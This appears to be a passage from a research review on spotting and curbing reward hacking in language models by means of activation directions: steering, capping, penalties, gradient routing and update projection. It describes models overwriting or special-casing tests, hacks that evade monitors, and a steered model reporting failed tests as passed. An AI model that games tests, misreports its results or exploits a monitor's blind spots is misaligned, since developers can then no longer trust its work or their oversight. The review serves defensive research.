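Detection worked best with λ at one to three times the average variance, where the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference in means. Steering worked best with λ at 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the plain difference. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the plain difference did. For sentiment, the best detector and the plain difference steered about equally well. A direction between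 them did better than either, though most of that advantage disappeared when detection and steering used matching texts. Across ten layers, three models and both concepts, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 cases.

This fits the earlier distinction between a probe's weights and the pattern the behavior produces. A developer could therefore whiten mean(F) − mean(U) for a monitor, but whiten it only lightly or not at all for steering. However, Sadeghi and Becker had labels for both classes and did not study hacking.

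When directions were transferred between models, detectors kept 81 to 91 percent of their advantage over guessing. Steering vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect, less than the detectors in 11 of 12 cases. A developer who moves a direction to a new model should therefore test steering again, even if detection still works.

### Whether better detection predicts better control

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight models 568 trivia questions, pushed back on the answers in several ways, and found a direction v by comparing cases where a model gave in with cases where it held firm on the same question. They then removed v at every layer by replacing each activation h with h − (v·h)v, and measured how often the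 model switched to a wrong answer on new questions.

| Model | AUC | Change in switching, percentage points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching fell from 17.8 to 13.0 percent, so about three quarters of the behavior remained. The direction in the smallest model had no clear effect, even though it detected capitulation significantly better than directions from shuffled labels. Statistically significant detection is therefore not enough to show that a direction controls the behavior.

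Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether removing its direction matters. But they tested removal on only three models, and it succeeded only in Qwen2.5-7B. The interval for the smallest model includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so only the Llama result rules out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. A fourth model, with an AUC of 0.720, passed their bar of 0.70, but they did not test removal on it. Their results do not establish 0.70, or any other number, as a threshold for control.

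Aamir and Bin Adil's conclusion also seems to conflict with the other studies, but the studies compare different things. Galeone and colleagues had a perfect detector that steered the wrong way, and Sadeghi and Becker's best detectors were not the best steering vectors. Aamir and Bin Adil used one recipe, the difference in means, on different models, so a higher AUC may mean that a model represents the behavior more clearly. Sadeghi and Becker changed the recipe within a model, where a higher AUC can just mean that the direction cancels more noise. Aamir and Bin Adil also labeled examples by what the model did, whereas Galeone and colleagues labeled them by the question.

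Braun's results support this reading. Across 36 datasets, steering was more reliable where the two classes were better separated along the difference in means. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no correlation between separation and steering success, perhaps because it measured the distance between the class means but not the spread of examples around them. So a good AUC for the plain difference in means is some evidence that steering will work, but a higher AUC obtained by changing the direction is not.

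### Steering against reward hacking

Meek and colleagues come closest to a full test on reward hacking. GLM-5, a large open-weight model, labeled each sentence of the rollouts. Its hacking labels had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels, so they contained a fair number of errors. Meek and colleagues used 24 of the 42 hacking rollouts to compute directions and 8 to choose a layer and other settings. They then tested on 30 other tasks, 10 of which the model had originally hacked.

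Let v_h and v_d be the hacking and decline vectors described earlier, each scaled to length one. The steering direction is

u = (v_h − v_d) / ‖v_h − v_d‖

They steered in two ways at layer 35, where u best separated hacking sentences from declining ones. One method adds a negative multiple of u at every reasoning token. The other applies the activation capping described earlier along u, with several thresholds.

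Capping comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which used it as a lower limit rather than an upper one, to keep a model's activations from falling too low along a direction for its usual assistant character. It set the threshold at about the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 samples, which was also close to the assistant's average. It had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, whereas Meek and colleagues needed only one. A cap is well suited to reducing hacking because the highest projection in the tokens before a code edit predicted a hack better than the average did.

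The table's hacking and honest-submission columns show results on tasks with deliberately wrong tests, and the last column shows results on the original versions of those tasks. Each percentage comes from 60 attempts.

| Intervention | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
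| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Add −2u | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Add −4u | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Add an optimized vector | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Rules against hacking in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Hacking fell by a large amount, and the model solved about as many ordinary tasks as before. But with 60 attempts, the 90 percent interval around each solve rate extends about 10 points either way, so a moderate loss of ability could go unnoticed. Capping was not clearly better than addition. The optimized vector also needed labels, because it was trained directly to make honest statements more likely and 108 hacking sentences less likely.

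Telling the model not to hack worked as well as most of the steering. Meek and colleagues argue that prompts are fragile and show that adding one sentence telling the model to disregard the rules undid most of the instruction's benefit. But they did not test steering with that sentence in the prompt. They also did not test a random or unrelated vector, so the table does not show how much of the reduction any similar disturbance would have caused.

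Steering had larger side effects in *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a UC San Diego thesis that subtracted a cheating direction from a coding model on 103 ImpossibleBench tasks. Steering throughout each attempt lowered cheating from 7.8 to 1.0 percent, but it also lowered legitimate solutions from 23.3 to 13.5 percent. Steering only while the model read its input lowered cheating to 3.8 percent, with a similar drop in legitimate solutions.

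Meek and colleagues' direction also affected other kinds of tasks, but more weakly. On 309 prompts from School of Reward Hacks that did not involve coding, adding −24u lowered hacking from 42 to 28 percent. This push, much stronger than the one needed for the coding tasks, was chosen using 91 other prompts from the same dataset. Meek and colleagues also had the model write stories in which a character has something to lose by answering a question honestly. Steering toward hacking made the characters lie more, but steering away from it had a smaller effect overall. In a story about a job applicant with an inflated résumé, the strongest push away from hacking coincided with a rise in lying from 70 to 90 percent. There were only 20 stories at each strength.

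### What the decline labels contribute

Without the decline labels, Meek and colleagues would have had only v_h. We can use the cosine of 0.35 between v_h and v_d to work out how different the result would have been. The cosine between v_h and u is

(1 − 0.35) / √(2 − 2·0.35) = 0.57

The rest of v_h, about two thirds of its squared length, is the component it shares with v_d. If that component represents finishing the task, steering against v_h would mostly push the model away from finishing. A direction computed from flagged sentences and a random sample of other sentences would have the same problem, because most of the sample would come from earlier in the model's reasoning.

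A developer may be able to remove part of this component without decline labels. Meek and colleagues computed an "approach to action" direction, e, by comparing tokens shortly before a tool call with tokens much earlier in the same stretch of reasoning. They balanced the two groups by position so that e would not just track how long the model had been reasoning. They excluded stretches with hacking or declining, but including them should matter little if they are rare in the pool.

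The cosine of e was 0.63 with the shared component and −0.24 with u. Removing e from v_h would raise v_h's cosine with u from 0.57 to 0.72. This is a useful gain, but nobody has tested whether the resulting direction steers better. The target u is also imperfect, because it has a negative cosine with e, so steering against u also pushes the model toward submitting its work.

Early submission could therefore explain some of the reduction in hacking. If it were the main reason, the share of attempts that ended with neither a hack nor an honest submission should have fallen. It rose from 13 percent without steering to 25 percent with the cap at −8, which is weak evidence that early submission was not the main reason.

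### Controlling hacking with a direction for something else

Steering along a direction can reduce hacking even if the direction doesn't represent hacking. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had models write short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved hacking. The difference in means between the two kinds of story gave them a direction they call task badness. They steered Qwen3.6-27B along it on a coding task with contradictory tests. The table gives the steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of the activations.

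| Strength | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| −0.125 | 83% |
| −0.25 | 39% |
| −0.375 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 0% |

On another task, adding the direction raised the cheating rate from 41 percent to 75 and then 87 percent. But the direction's level was a poor detector of cheating, since 73 percent of transcripts without cheating at some point reached the level at which others cheated. The rise in level within a transcript was more informative, with an AUC of 0.77.

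At a strength of −0.25, the model still identified the tests as contradictory and kept trying honest fixes for longer. At −0.5, cheating fell to zero because the model had largely lost the ability to recognize failure. In 13 of 20 attempts, it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed.

A hacking direction may also be active when the model does not hack. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) fine-tuned models on benign examples, hacking examples or mixtures of the two, then put them in a text-based game with loopholes. The Qwen version trained only on hacks had the highest average score on a hacking monitor, but a version trained on a mixture used the loopholes much more. Steering against a hacking direction reduced exploits only in some of the versions trained on mixtures.

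### Tests for a direction built from F and U

A direction is faithful if it tracks and affects the intended behavior. No single test can establish that mean(F) − mean(U) is faithful, because each test below catches only some errors.

| Test | Exposes | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the direction from different tasks | Too few flags, or reliance on a few tasks | Biased or wrong flags that affect every task |
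| Steering with random vectors | Effects of disturbing the model in general | Effects of something related to hacking, such as difficulty |
| Steering with unrelated semantic directions | Effects that many meaningful directions share | Related properties that nobody included |
| Holding out a type of hack | A direction that tracks one method of hacking | Types that nobody has found |
| Comparing with simple output checks | A detector that adds nothing | Whether steering works |
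| Varying strength and sign | An effect at one lucky strength, or one caused by damage | A direction for a cause of hacking, such as task badness |
| Measuring side effects | Lost abilities | Abilities that nobody measured |
| Checking a small verified set | Errors in the flags, and hacks that take a new form after steering | Rare types, and hacks that reviewers do not recognize |

Developers running the split-half check described earlier should divide F and U by task. A low cosine between the two resulting directions is a warning but does not prove steering will fail. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for the same behavior from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, yet all seven types worked on average. Having few examples also limits how hard a developer can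 steer. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?*, 10 examples were enough to find a direction, but 100 or more allowed stronger steering before the model's text became incoherent.

**Control vectors.** A control vector should affect the model on neutral text as much as the direction being tested does, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker matched random vectors in this way and found that they raised abstention on inconsistent wrong answers by 7, 9 and 1 points in the three models. The "unknown" direction raised it by 44, 30 and 18 points, and would have looked somewhat more effective than it was without the random vectors for comparison.

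A direction from a meaningful but unrelated contrast, such as vampires versus werewolves, is a stricter control than a random vector, which is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the model represents. The strictest controls are directions for plausible alternative explanations, such as hard versus easy tasks, honest failure versus honest success, and the end versus the start of a stretch of reasoning. If one of these reduces hacking as much as mean(F) − mean(U) does, a developer cannot attribute the reduction to a representation of hacking. In comparisons of this kind, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that a direction for task badness reduced cheating more than directions for desperation or task impossibility did.

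If F contains both overwriting and special-casing, the developer can test the direction on a held-out type of hack by computing it from only the flagged examples of overwriting and testing it on special-casing. If F contains only overwriting, they need special-casing examples from an audit. They should test detection and steering separately, since either may transfer without the other.

**Output checks.** A probe with an AUC of 0.99 adds nothing if a simple check already finds every case of a loophole. That check may be a text search for a redefined run_tests() function, a log of changed files, or the length of the output. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, the model's confidence in its own output detected wrong answers better than the probe did in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. A direction's AUC on rollouts that pass all the simple checks is more useful than its AUC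 on all rollouts. A direction could also be valuable if it gives a warning before the model acts.

If subtracting a direction reduces hacking, adding it should increase hacking, at least over a moderate range. If hacking drops in both cases, that suggests steering is just damaging the model. To see an increase, the developer needs tasks that the model hacks only sometimes, because a hacking rate of 97 percent can barely rise.

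To check steering for side effects, the developer should measure the model's success on ordinary tasks, and also give it failing tests to see whether it reports them correctly. A model that mistakes failing tests for passing ones may still do well on tasks it can solve easily. Testing this is particularly important for a direction computed from flags. If the monitor mistakes honest failures for hacks, the direction will partly represent failure, and steering against it might make the model worse at noticing or admitting failure.

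A verified set should contain hacks, honest failures and honest successes that people have checked. These should preferably come from the same tasks, and from a random audit rather than from F. With 20 hacks and 200 honest rollouts, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a set of this size is enough to reject a poor detector but too small to choose between two good ones.

The developer should also have people check rollouts produced with steering, because the original monitor may miss a shift from overwriting to special-casing. These checks require a fair number of rollouts, since even zero hacks in 60 attempts is consistent with a true rate of about 5 percent. The developer should also compare results task by task, because steering that works on average can still have the opposite effect on individual examples.

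## Using the direction to constrain training

Steering, including the capping that Meek and colleagues tested, has to run for as long as the model is in use. A developer can also use a direction during training, so that the finished model hacks less without further intervention. But mistakes in training are harder to undo, because a developer can switch off a bad steering vector at any time but may have to retrain a model that has learned from thousands of badly chosen updates.

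None of the studies below computed its direction as mean(F) − mean(U), so what follows for such a direction is partly derivation.

### Where a direction can enter training

A direction gives each rollout a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. Most simply, the developer can drop flagged rollouts before computing an update. They can instead keep the flagged rollouts and subtract a penalty from their reward, either a fixed amount or one that grows with the score. In GRPO, they can also compare scores within a group and reduce the advantage of the high-scoring rollouts.

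Gradient routing confines the updates from flagged rollouts to a part of the model that the developer deletes after training, and leaves the reward unchanged. Projection keeps or removes the part of the weight changes that lies along chosen directions, so individual rollouts don't need to be flagged.

| Method | What it needs most | What a tilted direction does |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping flagged rollouts | Recall, because the model learns from every missed hack | Teaches the model the types of hack it misses |
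| Subtracting a penalty | Recall well above the false-alarm rate, and calibrated scores if the penalty grows with the score | Makes the missed types more profitable than honest work, or punishes honest work that resembles hacking |
| Discounting the advantage | The right order within each group, but no threshold or class prior | Discounts the high scorers in a group even if none of them hacked |
| Routing gradients | Probably precision, since it tolerates many missed hacks | Stores honest skills in the part that the developer deletes |
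| Projecting updates | A faithful direction | Blocks learning of whatever else the direction represents |

A direction that partly reflects which task the model is attempting does the least harm when the developer compares scores within a group of attempts at the same task, because the task adds about the same amount to every score. With the same direction, a fixed threshold could flag nearly every attempt at some tasks and none at others.

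### What hacking and honest solving earn

A penalty works only if hacking earns less on average than trying honestly. In the run_tests() environment, a successful hack or an honest solution earns 3.5, and an honest failure that compiles earns 0.5. Let r be the monitor's recall, f its false-alarm rate, k the share of honest attempts that succeed and P the penalty. The average rewards are

hacking: 3.5 − P·r

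honest attempt: 0.5 + 3k − P·f

and honest work pays better if P(r − f) > 3(1 − k).

Wong and colleagues usually set P to 3, the same as the reward for a correct solution. If the monitor penalizes 90 percent of hacks and 10 percent of honest attempts, and the solve rate is 35 percent, then hacking earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25.

The table repeats this calculation for other monitors from their coding experiments, using error rates from before training. The simulated monitors flip a random share of the true labels. The judges are language models with a general description of reward hacking in their prompt. One probe learned from outside datasets about deception and sycophancy. The other, the in-domain probe, learned from hacks in earlier runs of the same environment. (Its false-alarm rate follows from its accuracy, precision and recall.)

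| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | Hacking earns | Honest attempt earns | Solve rate at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 20% |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 60% |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 | 36% |
| Judge, Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 5% | 0.89 | 1.41 | 18% |
| Probe, outside data | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 | 59% |
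| Probe, in-domain | 92% | 6% | 0.74 | 1.38 | 13% |

The model solved only about 20 percent of these problems before training, so several of the monitors would have made hacking the better choice from the start.

Because GRPO works problem by problem, the penalty is most likely to fail on hard problems. If no honest attempt succeeds, k is 0 and the condition becomes P(r − f) > 3. A penalty of 3 cannot meet it, since even with a perfect monitor a hack earns the same reward as an honest failure. With the 90 percent monitor, the penalty would have to exceed 3.75.

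If the direction detects one type of hack much better than another, its average recall is misleading. The earlier judge catches 90 percent of overwriting and 10 percent of special-casing, but its overall recall is 82 percent because most hacks are overwriting. If it flags 5 percent of honest attempts, the average reward is 1.04 for hacking and 1.40 for honest work, so training looks safe. But the average reward is 0.8 for overwriting and 3.2 for special-casing, so training would reduce overwriting and reinforce special-casing.

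In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed this outcome on the number puzzles from Countdown-Code. Their monitor caught every case in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other hack. When they penalized the flagged rollouts, Qwen3-8B stopped replacing the test, but in about 26 percent of attempts it removed one of the test's checks instead. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

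### Penalties and dropped rollouts in three environments

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three environments, using ten random seeds for each setting. The first is the coding environment with the run_tests() loophole. The second is a medical chat in which the model gets half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In the third, the model writes short biographies, and the reward counts detail twice, which encourages the model to invent facts.

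In the coding environment, most runs still ended in hacking when the penalties came from the outside-data probe or the Qwen3 235B judge. The reward calculation predicts this result for the probe, but for the judge it predicts that hacking and honest work would earn nearly the same reward. It doesn't explain why the simulated monitor with 70 percent accuracy did at least as well as both, since hacking should have earned much more reward than honest work under that monitor.

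The calculation also doesn't distinguish between two of the judges, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B. They had almost the same recall and false-alarm rate before training, but the model solved 19.4 percent of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 and 12.7 percent after training with Qwen3 235B. Training against a monitor can make it unreliable, so error rates measured before training are not enough to choose a monitor.

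Dropping rollouts has a different weakness. The model learns nothing from a dropped rollout, but hacks that the monitor misses keep their full reward, so hacking spreads more slowly but is still reinforced. If 10 percent of rollouts are hacks, a monitor with 90 percent recall and a 10 percent false-alarm rate leaves 1.2 percent hacks among the remaining rollouts. If half are hacks, it leaves 10 percent.

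Wong and colleagues found that stronger intervention suppressed hacking better. Small penalties and monitors with low recall did not prevent it. But when they doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40 percent of runs degenerated into mostly wrong answers. They recommend accepting more false alarms in exchange for higher recall. For probes, they recommend dropping flagged rollouts rather than penalizing them, although some runs where they were dropped still ended in hacking.

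The in-domain probe gave the best results in the coding environment. Wong and colleagues trained it on outputs from three runs where hacking had broken out, then used it to penalize hacks in new runs. Hacking did not break out when they repeated those three seeds, and the probe also suppressed it on seven new ones. A developer could copy this by letting one run fail, collecting its hacks and starting again. But a program had correctly labeled every rollout used to train this probe, so the training data had no hidden hacks or selective flags.

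Training on easier problems also reduced hacking. Without any monitor, all runs hacked when the model initially solved 20 percent of the problems, but only 60 percent of runs hacked when it initially solved 49 percent. This may be because GRPO gives a hack a smaller advantage when more honest attempts succeed. In a group of 16, a single hack gets an advantage of +3.87 if every honest attempt fails, but only +0.88 if eight of them succeed.

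In the other two environments, Wong and colleagues used easier problems and lower thresholds, along with a stronger judge or, for probes, dropping. In the medical chat environment, these changes lowered hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, they lowered hacking by 86 points with the judge but only 9 with the probe.

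### Discounting the advantage

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a direction in the reward calculation. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about taking illegitimate shortcuts, none about coding. In one pair, one sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the other describes solving the underlying problem. They computed the direction as a difference in means from 60 pairs, and it ranked the two sentences correctly in all 20 remaining pairs.

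They then trained small models on programming problems with the same rewards as above and allowed them to rewrite run_tests(). On these rollouts, the shortcut direction separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUC of 0.970, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. This is a strong result for a direction found from sentences that never mention code. But all the hacks rewrote the tests, so the result is little evidence that the direction would detect special-casing.

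Their method, Advantage Modification, starts by standardizing each rollout's score s within its group:

z = (s − mean of the group) / max(standard deviation of the group, 0.1)

It then changes the reward q in one of two ways, where g is the logistic function and α sets the strength:

additive: q′ = q − α·max(z, 0)

multiplicative: q′ = q·(1 − α·g(z)) if z > 0, and q′ = q otherwise

GRPO computes advantages from the new rewards as usual. (The paper takes the score from the last token of the prompt. That would give every attempt in a group the same score, so the experiments presumably used activations from the response.)

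The table gives results for α = 2. Wu and Tang measured hacking when the model could rewrite the tests, and solve rates when it could not rewrite them. For the second row, they removed the direction from the model's activations while it generated the training rollouts. The last row shows models trained without the loophole.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, hacked | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacked | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
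|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

On Qwen3-8B, the multiplicative version reduced hacking from 75.2 to 16.0 percent and raised the solve rate from 14.0 to 24.5 percent. It also preserved general coding skill better. Phi-4-mini solved 65.2 percent of HumanEval problems with it and 57.3 percent without it.

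Wu and Tang attribute the multiplicative version's advantage to its concentration on rollouts with high rewards. Another possible reason, based on the formulas, is that at α = 2 it reverses the sign of the reward for every rollout that scores above average. For these rollouts z is positive, so g(z) exceeds 0.5 and the factor 1 − 2g(z) is negative. The reward for a hack with z = 1 falls from 3.5 to −1.6 under the multiplicative version, but only to 1.5 under the additive one, which is still more than an honest failure receives.

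The additive version also weakens as hacking spreads. Suppose all hacks in a group have one score and all honest attempts have a lower one. If a share h of the group hacks, each hack has z = √((1 − h)/h). At α = 2, its reward falls below 0.5 only if h is less than about 31 percent. The multiplicative version has no such limit at α = 2, but at α = 1 training rewards hacking again once h passes about 24 percent. In Wu and Tang's tests on Phi-4-mini, raising α from 1 to 2 reduced hacking from 84.0 to 24.9 percent.

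When Wu and Tang applied the method in training without a loophole, Phi-4-mini's solve rate was 15.0 percent, compared with 15.2 percent without the method. Reversing rewards should hurt honest work more than this, because some rollouts in every group score above average on the direction, and an honest solution just above the average would lose its entire reward. Perhaps correct solutions mostly scored below their group's average. A direction that gave correct solutions higher scores, for example because it also gave high scores to elaborate code, could do much more damage.

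Wu and Tang constructed their pairs, so their study is a comparison case for directions from flags. Standardizing within a group would suit mean(F) − mean(U) well because it cancels the factor 1 − π, apart from the effect of the 0.1 floor. Hidden hacks in the pool would therefore have little effect. Selection bias would remain, because it changes the order of rollouts within a group.

### Routing gradients and missing labels

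Ward and colleagues add two small sets of neurons to every layer of a model, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Both are active while the model generates rollouts. An unflagged rollout updates both adapters, and a flagged one updates only the forget adapter. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter. They also train the retain adapter alone on a separate task without the loophole, so the model still works once the forget adapter is gone.

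On the number puzzles where penalties had led to a different hack, this method reduced the hacking rate to 1.6 percent, from 4.7 percent before reinforcement learning. The solve rate rose from 60 to 79 percent. When every rollout updated both adapters, the hacking rate was still about 22 percent after one was deleted, so the method depended on using the flags to decide which adapters each rollout updated.

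One comparison method computed a difference in means from hacking and honest rollouts, added it to the activations during training and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the behavior during training, the model should learn less of it. This reduced hacking on the puzzles but did not eliminate it. The model's solve rate on HumanEval also fell from 61 percent before training to 36 percent.

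Routing can work with few flags. In six toy environments with a 135-million-parameter model, Ward and colleagues lowered the monitor's recall on the hacks it could detect from 100 to 10 percent. Routing led to less hacking than penalties at every level, but often to worse task performance. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on agent transcripts, half of which contained hacks. They flagged a random 20 percent of the hacks, which closely matches the random-flagging assumption and left a pool with about 44 percent hacks.

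When prompted to hack, the resulting model did so on none of 99 tasks. The untrained model hacked on about 30 percent, as did a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, most methods had low hacking rates, and routing had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found similar tolerance for missing labels in *Beyond Data Filtering*, where they removed knowledge instead of behavior. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories and used routing to try to confine Spanish to a removable part. When they instead dropped the labeled Spanish texts, the model learned Spanish from even a few unlabeled ones. With routing, its Spanish improved much more slowly as the unlabeled share grew. They also cite earlier versions of routing that worked when labels covered only half of the unwanted examples.

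One explanation is absorption, in which unflagged hacks mostly strengthen the removable part once that part handles hacking. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for this weak. In the number puzzles, the model may have had little to gain from other hacks because the flagged one already earned reward.

Routing tolerates missing flags, but not every bias in which hacks are flagged. When Ward and colleagues swapped the hacks that the monitor could and could not detect in one toy environment, the trained model hacked about 60 percent of the time. Their experiments don't vary the number of false flags. Honest rollouts with false flags would train only the forget adapter, and the model would lose what it learned from them, so routing probably needs flags with high precision.

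That requirement is hard for a direction to meet. In 2026, an independent researcher tried to route gradients in Qwen3-4B using a direction from about 20 constructed pairs of hacking and honest solutions. Hacking fell from 32 percent to zero, but it also fell to zero with a direction for vampires versus werewolves, and to 9 percent with a random direction.

The cause was a confound. The researcher had inserted four hacks from another source into each batch to make hacking appear sooner, while the model being trained had written everything else. A direction could therefore succeed by separating the two sources, without detecting hacks.

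The researcher then tested the directions on rollouts that the model had written itself. The measure was an F-beta score with β = 0.5, which favors precision:

F = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

In the residual stream, directions from handwritten and model-written pairs scored 0.37 and 0.33, not far above the vampire direction's 0.26. A direction fitted to the true labels scored 0.69. More accurate flags could therefore help a lot, but even perfect labels would have left many mistakes in this setting.

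In a final experiment, the researcher used the direction only to initialize two halves of an adapter with opposite signs, then let every rollout update both halves. Deleting the half that started on the hacking side lowered the hacking rate from 0.529 to 0.195. With the signs reversed, the rate after deletion was 0.22, which is hardly different given that evaluations used 32 prompts. Much of the drop may therefore have come from deleting half of what the model had learned, regardless of the direction.

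### Projecting updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, take the opposite approach and specify what the model may learn. Their directions come from changes in the model's weights, not from its activations. The method, trusted-direction projection, has three steps:

1. Train the model briefly on clean, supervised examples and record how each weight matrix changes.
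2. Use singular value decomposition to find the K output directions along which the matrix changed most. These form the columns of U, with singular values σ₁ to σ_K.
3. During reinforcement learning, replace each gradient G with UΛUᵀG, where Λ is a diagonal matrix that weights each direction by its share of the sum of the singular values.

The motivation for constraining training is that a clean run kept changing the weights in much the same directions. Between steps 20 and 80, the similarity of the main direction averaged about 0.8 across layers in the clean run, and it was roughly 0.2 lower in a run that learned to hack.

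Deng and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems with a loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary training, the model exploited the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps. With K = 1, it did not reach that point in 400 steps, and with K = 5 or 10, it did not exploit the loophole for about 200 steps. The table shows the reward without the loophole.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
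|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

These results are good, but they come from a preliminary workshop paper on one small model. The reward also barely changed between the first and second pass, so the projection may work partly by limiting how much the model learns overall. A larger K allows more learning but constrains hacking less.

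The method needs no examples of hacking, but it does need a clean reference run. F and U can't provide one, because an unflagged rollout may be a hack. The developer would need verified honest solutions, and the trusted directions might not cover skills missing from those solutions.

With a direction v from F and U, a developer could instead remove v from the updates. For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, they would replace each weight change ΔW with (I − vvᵀ)ΔW, where I is the identity matrix. The weight change then cannot write along v. They should apply the projection to the final weight change, because optimizers such as Adam rescale each entry of the gradient and would partly undo an earlier projection. The model could still learn to hack through other directions or by changing the inputs to that matrix. If v also represented finishing a task, the projection would also make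 finishing tasks harder to learn.

*HARVE* (2026) applies similar algebra to learned reward models, which score a response as w·h, where h is the final activation. It computes a hacking direction from matched good and hacked responses, using pairs that fooled the reward model, and removes that direction from w. The score then no longer depends on the component of h along that direction. If the direction is tilted, the reward model would also ignore some legitimate differences in quality.

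### Refreshing flags and directions

A policy can change during training until neither the flags nor the direction fits its current behavior. In Wong and colleagues' biography environment, the outside-data probe caught 68 percent of hacks in a test before training but only about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged during training. Wu and Tang saw the form of hacking change within a single run. In the first ten steps, the models wrote replacement tests that their own code failed, so flags from those steps would have come mostly from failed hacks. The models then made honest attempts for about 15 steps before hacking again, this time with tests that checked nothing.

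The representation may be more stable. After training, Wu and Tang recomputed the shortcut direction from the same sentences, and its cosine with the original was at least 0.99. But a high cosine does not guarantee that new hacks will still score high along the direction, so a developer should check recall on recent, verified hacks as well as the cosine between the old and new directions.

Each refresh needs a random sample of current rollouts, taken before the developer drops any. People or an independent monitor should provide the new flags. If the developer flags the highest scorers on the current direction v, and activations in the pool are roughly normal, then

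mean(F) − mean(U) = cΣ_U v

for some positive number c, whether or not v has anything to do with hacking. Repeating this turns v toward the direction in which the pool varies most. In the earlier toy pool with 30 percent hacks, where the task causes most of the variation, a perfect direction would have a cosine of 0.91 with δ after one round and 0.82 after three.

If the intervention works, the model will produce few new hacks. The developer can then run stored rollouts through the current model to recompute their activations. The rollouts in F and U should all come from the same earlier checkpoint, because comparing old hacks with new honest work would repeat the confound that let the vampire direction succeed.

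Trusted directions can also go out of date, and Deng and colleagues report early positive results from refreshing theirs during training. How often to refresh depends on how fast the policy changes. A hack could spread suddenly between scheduled refreshes, so a developer might also refresh whenever reward rises faster than the solve rate on verified tasks. If an audit then finds a type of hack that the direction doesn't detect, the developer should return to a checkpoint from before it spread, because a new direction only affects later training steps.
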